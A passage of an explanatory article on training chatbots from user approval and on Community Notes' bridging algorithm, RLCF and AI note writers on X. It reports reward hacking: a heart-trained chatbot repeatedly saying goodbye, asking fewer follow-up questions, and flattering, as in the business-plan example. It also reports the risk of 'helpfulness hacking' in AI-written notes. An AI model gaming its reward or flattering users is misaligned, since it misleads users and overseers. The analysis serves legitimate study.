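| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

An increase of 28% means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and give many hearts. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the moderate version's gain might be indistinguishable from zero.

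Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry scores have no true zero. The difference in scores is more informative. If the scores are still on the Bradley–Terry scale, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

People often use a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version began to say goodbye repeatedly for no reason. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

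The reward model nevertheless predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

### Why sincere approval can mislead

Cobot got much of its feedback from a few enthusiasts. Han and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of heart reactions at Meta came from personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the chatbot. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users rarely react well to a refusal, even an appropriate one, and those who quietly stop using the chatbot leave no reaction.

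Suppose 100,000 of a million messages offer companionship and earn 700 hearts, while the other 900,000 provide information and earn 300. If a gushing tone doubles the hearts for companionship and halves those for information, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,550, even though users liked the new tone less in the informational messages, which are nine-tenths of the total.

Another cause, besides uneven participation, is that a reaction judges one answer, whereas training changes how the model answers everybody. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether their business plans are sound, and 20 are. People press thumbs-up 10% of the time after praise and 4% of the time after criticism. A candid model, which praises the 20 sound plans and criticises the rest, gets 5.2 thumbs-up on average, while a model that praises every plan gets 10.

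Each of those ten people is sincerely pleased, but the second model's praise is uninformative because it praises good and bad plans alike. If the 100 people could choose beforehand which model to consult, they might all pick the candid one, but they cannot express that choice with the buttons. Rules that discourage lying would not help either, because nobody in this example lies.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

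Contributors to Community Notes propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if an algorithm finds that people with different viewpoints consider it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published this algorithm under the system's original name. It codes the ratings as numbers from 0 to 1 and predicts rater u's rating of note n as

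rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a global average level, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and fₙ is the note's slant. The note intercept iₙ is the support that the other terms don't account for, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the same core model and treats each rater and note as a point on an axis with a camp on either side of zero.

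The software infers which camp a rater belongs to from who has agreed with whom. According to Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the axis closely follows political leaning, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

In the following example, μ is 0.5. The first note appeals only to the left (iₙ = 0, fₙ = −0.4), and the second appeals to both sides (iₙ = 0.4, fₙ = 0).

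| Rater | Leniency iᵤ | Viewpoint fᵤ | Rating of the slanted note | Rating of the shared note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, left | −0.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lenient, left | +0.1 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict, right | −0.1 | +1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Lenient, right | +0.1 | +1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Lenient raters give each note 0.2 more than strict raters from the same camp. The rater intercepts account for this difference, so having lenient raters doesn't give a note an advantage. The left-wing raters score both notes the same, so only the right-wing ratings show which one is slanted. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, a vote that splits by viewpoint produces a large fₙ and a small iₙ, while approval from both sides produces the reverse.

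An early version of Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". If 19 of every 20 people who rated the slanted note were on the left, its average rating would be 0.86, enough to pass, but its intercept would still be 0. The newer algorithm counts a note as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40, which the shared note just reaches. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and anything in between needs more ratings.

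Before anyone on the right has rated a note, the software can't tell whether the left's approval reflects quality or slant. It leans towards slant, because it minimises

Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (squared factors),

where the factors are the viewpoints and slants. Suppose raters with a viewpoint of −1 all rate a new note 0.4 above their usual level. An intercept of 0.4 would explain this, and so would a slant of −0.4. With the other values fixed, the cheapest exact explanation combines an intercept of 0.07 with a slant of −0.33. The note therefore stays far below the threshold until people on the right also approve of it.

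If the two camps are equally far from zero and we ignore the penalties, the note intercept is the average of the camps' extra approval, however many raters each camp has. Raters of average leniency who start from 0.5 can add at most 0.5. If one camp strongly approves of a note and the other stays at 0.5, the intercept is at most 0.25. For the intercept to reach 0.40, each camp must give the note an average rating of at least 0.8, so either camp can block a note.

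After a first round of scoring, Wojcik and colleagues also remove anyone whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts or who wrote too many unhelpful notes, then fit the model again. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. Like other reliability estimates, they can exclude honest dissenters as well as careless contributors.

### Accuracy, coverage and delay

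To choose an algorithm, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by the new type of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Picking the best performer in a survey tends to exaggerate its advantage. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the reduction was 26%, although that survey also included notes with scores somewhat below the publication threshold.

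In the later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful, so the algorithm had not removed the partisan gap. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises later evidence. One study found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. The accuracy figure comes from a subject with good medical sources and may not hold for breaking news or political disputes.

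Coverage is weaker because most notes remain undecided. Among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a final verdict, 10.4% count as helpful, 9.0% count as not helpful, and about 80% are undecided. Ten ratings is the practical minimum for helpful status, and 54% of all undecided notes have fewer.

Notes also take time to write and rate, and a note can't undo reposts made before it appeared. Miller and colleagues report how old posts were when they entered the lists that X offers to AI note writers. The median age was about ten hours for the list with the strongest demand for notes, and about three hours for the largest list, which requires less evidence that users want a note.

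### True notes that one side rejects

The formula has no term for whether a note is accurate. Suppose a note is correct, but users on the left rate it 0.9 on average and users on the right rate it 0.4. Relative to a baseline of 0.5, its intercept is (0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.15, which is too low for X to show it. Critics of such scoring object that it keeps accurate corrections from being shown on the subjects that divide people most.

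A defender could reply that people who reject a note are unlikely to learn from it. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argue that the system's legitimacy comes from its diverse raters. Showing notes that one camp opposes could make that camp trust the system less. But readers without a firm view might have learned from the hidden note. The share of undecided notes doesn't settle the argument, because some of those notes are wrong, badly written or unnecessary.

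The power to block notes also attracts organised campaigns. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note reached helpful status in about three hours, but the account behind the claim then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate it unhelpful. About a day later, the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

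Agreement between camps doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If both sides share a mistaken belief, a false note that fits that belief can get a high intercept.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, propose letting language models write notes while only people rate them. They would also use the ratings to train the models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

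1. A reward model learns to predict how different types of raters would rate a note.
2. The software combines these simulated ratings into an expected note intercept.
3. The language model trains with this intercept as its reward.

The reward can rank drafts differently from average approval. Suppose 80% of a note's raters are on the left, and the baseline is again 0.5. One draft would get 1.0 from the left and 0.2 from the right, and another would get 0.8 from both. The first has the higher average (0.84 against 0.80) but the lower intercept (0.1 against 0.3). A writer trained on average approval would learn to produce the first draft, and one trained on intercepts would learn to produce the second.

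*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF for a different method, which trains on preferences inferred from citations. Citations show what a research community pays attention to, but they don't identify work that appeals to opposing camps.

Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well researched without being accurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also learn a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest rewarding novelty as well as predicted helpfulness. Human writers might lose interest if models wrote most of the notes, and raters might not keep up with the number of notes.

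### Results from 2026

Li and Bakker tested a note writer built from general-purpose language models, without any training on community feedback. It published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and 13.1% of them reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. However, X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so AI notes often arrived later. The median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51, and the scoring penalty pulls notes with few ratings towards zero.

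When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. They report that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes, and the simple averages support this. But in their statistical model, the AI notes' advantage on the 0–1 scale was about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters and about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters were also more likely to call an AI note unnecessary than a human one, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

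X's own Community Writer trains on community feedback. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe a version of the company's Grok model that they trained further on what people had found helpful. Other models choose which posts deserve a note, filter the drafts and delete notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status. Its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to reach it as everyone else's. They received only 22% of all ratings, partly because the software deletes weak notes early. Across all writers, the daily number of helpful notes grew by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers in September 2025.

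Miller and colleagues evaluate the system as a whole, so their results don't separate the effect of training on feedback from the effects of choosing posts and filtering drafts. They also describe the training in general terms, so it is unclear how closely it follows the proposal to use predicted intercepts as rewards.

Choosing posts by their chance of success may make the coverage problem worse for disputed subjects. X allows an AI writer 50 notes a day if its rate of helpful notes minus its rate of unhelpful ones is 10%, and up to 500 if the difference is 20%. A writer therefore has a reason to avoid posts on which raters will split. The Community Writer considers only 17% of posts on the largest list. The full list includes 73% of the posts that received a helpful human note, but the selection keeps only 56%.

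People still write notes on some posts that AI writers don't cover. Of the posts with a helpful note, 30% have notes only from humans and 42% only from AI. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw no need to write an alternative. It could also mean that fast AI writers discourage human ones, as Li and colleagues feared.

Miller and colleagues measure the Community Writer's success by ratings, speed and views. Helpfulness hacking would also improve ratings and views, so detecting it would take an independent check of the facts in AI-written notes. The 97% accuracy figure comes from a study published in 2024, before the first AI writer joined, so it doesn't cover these notes.
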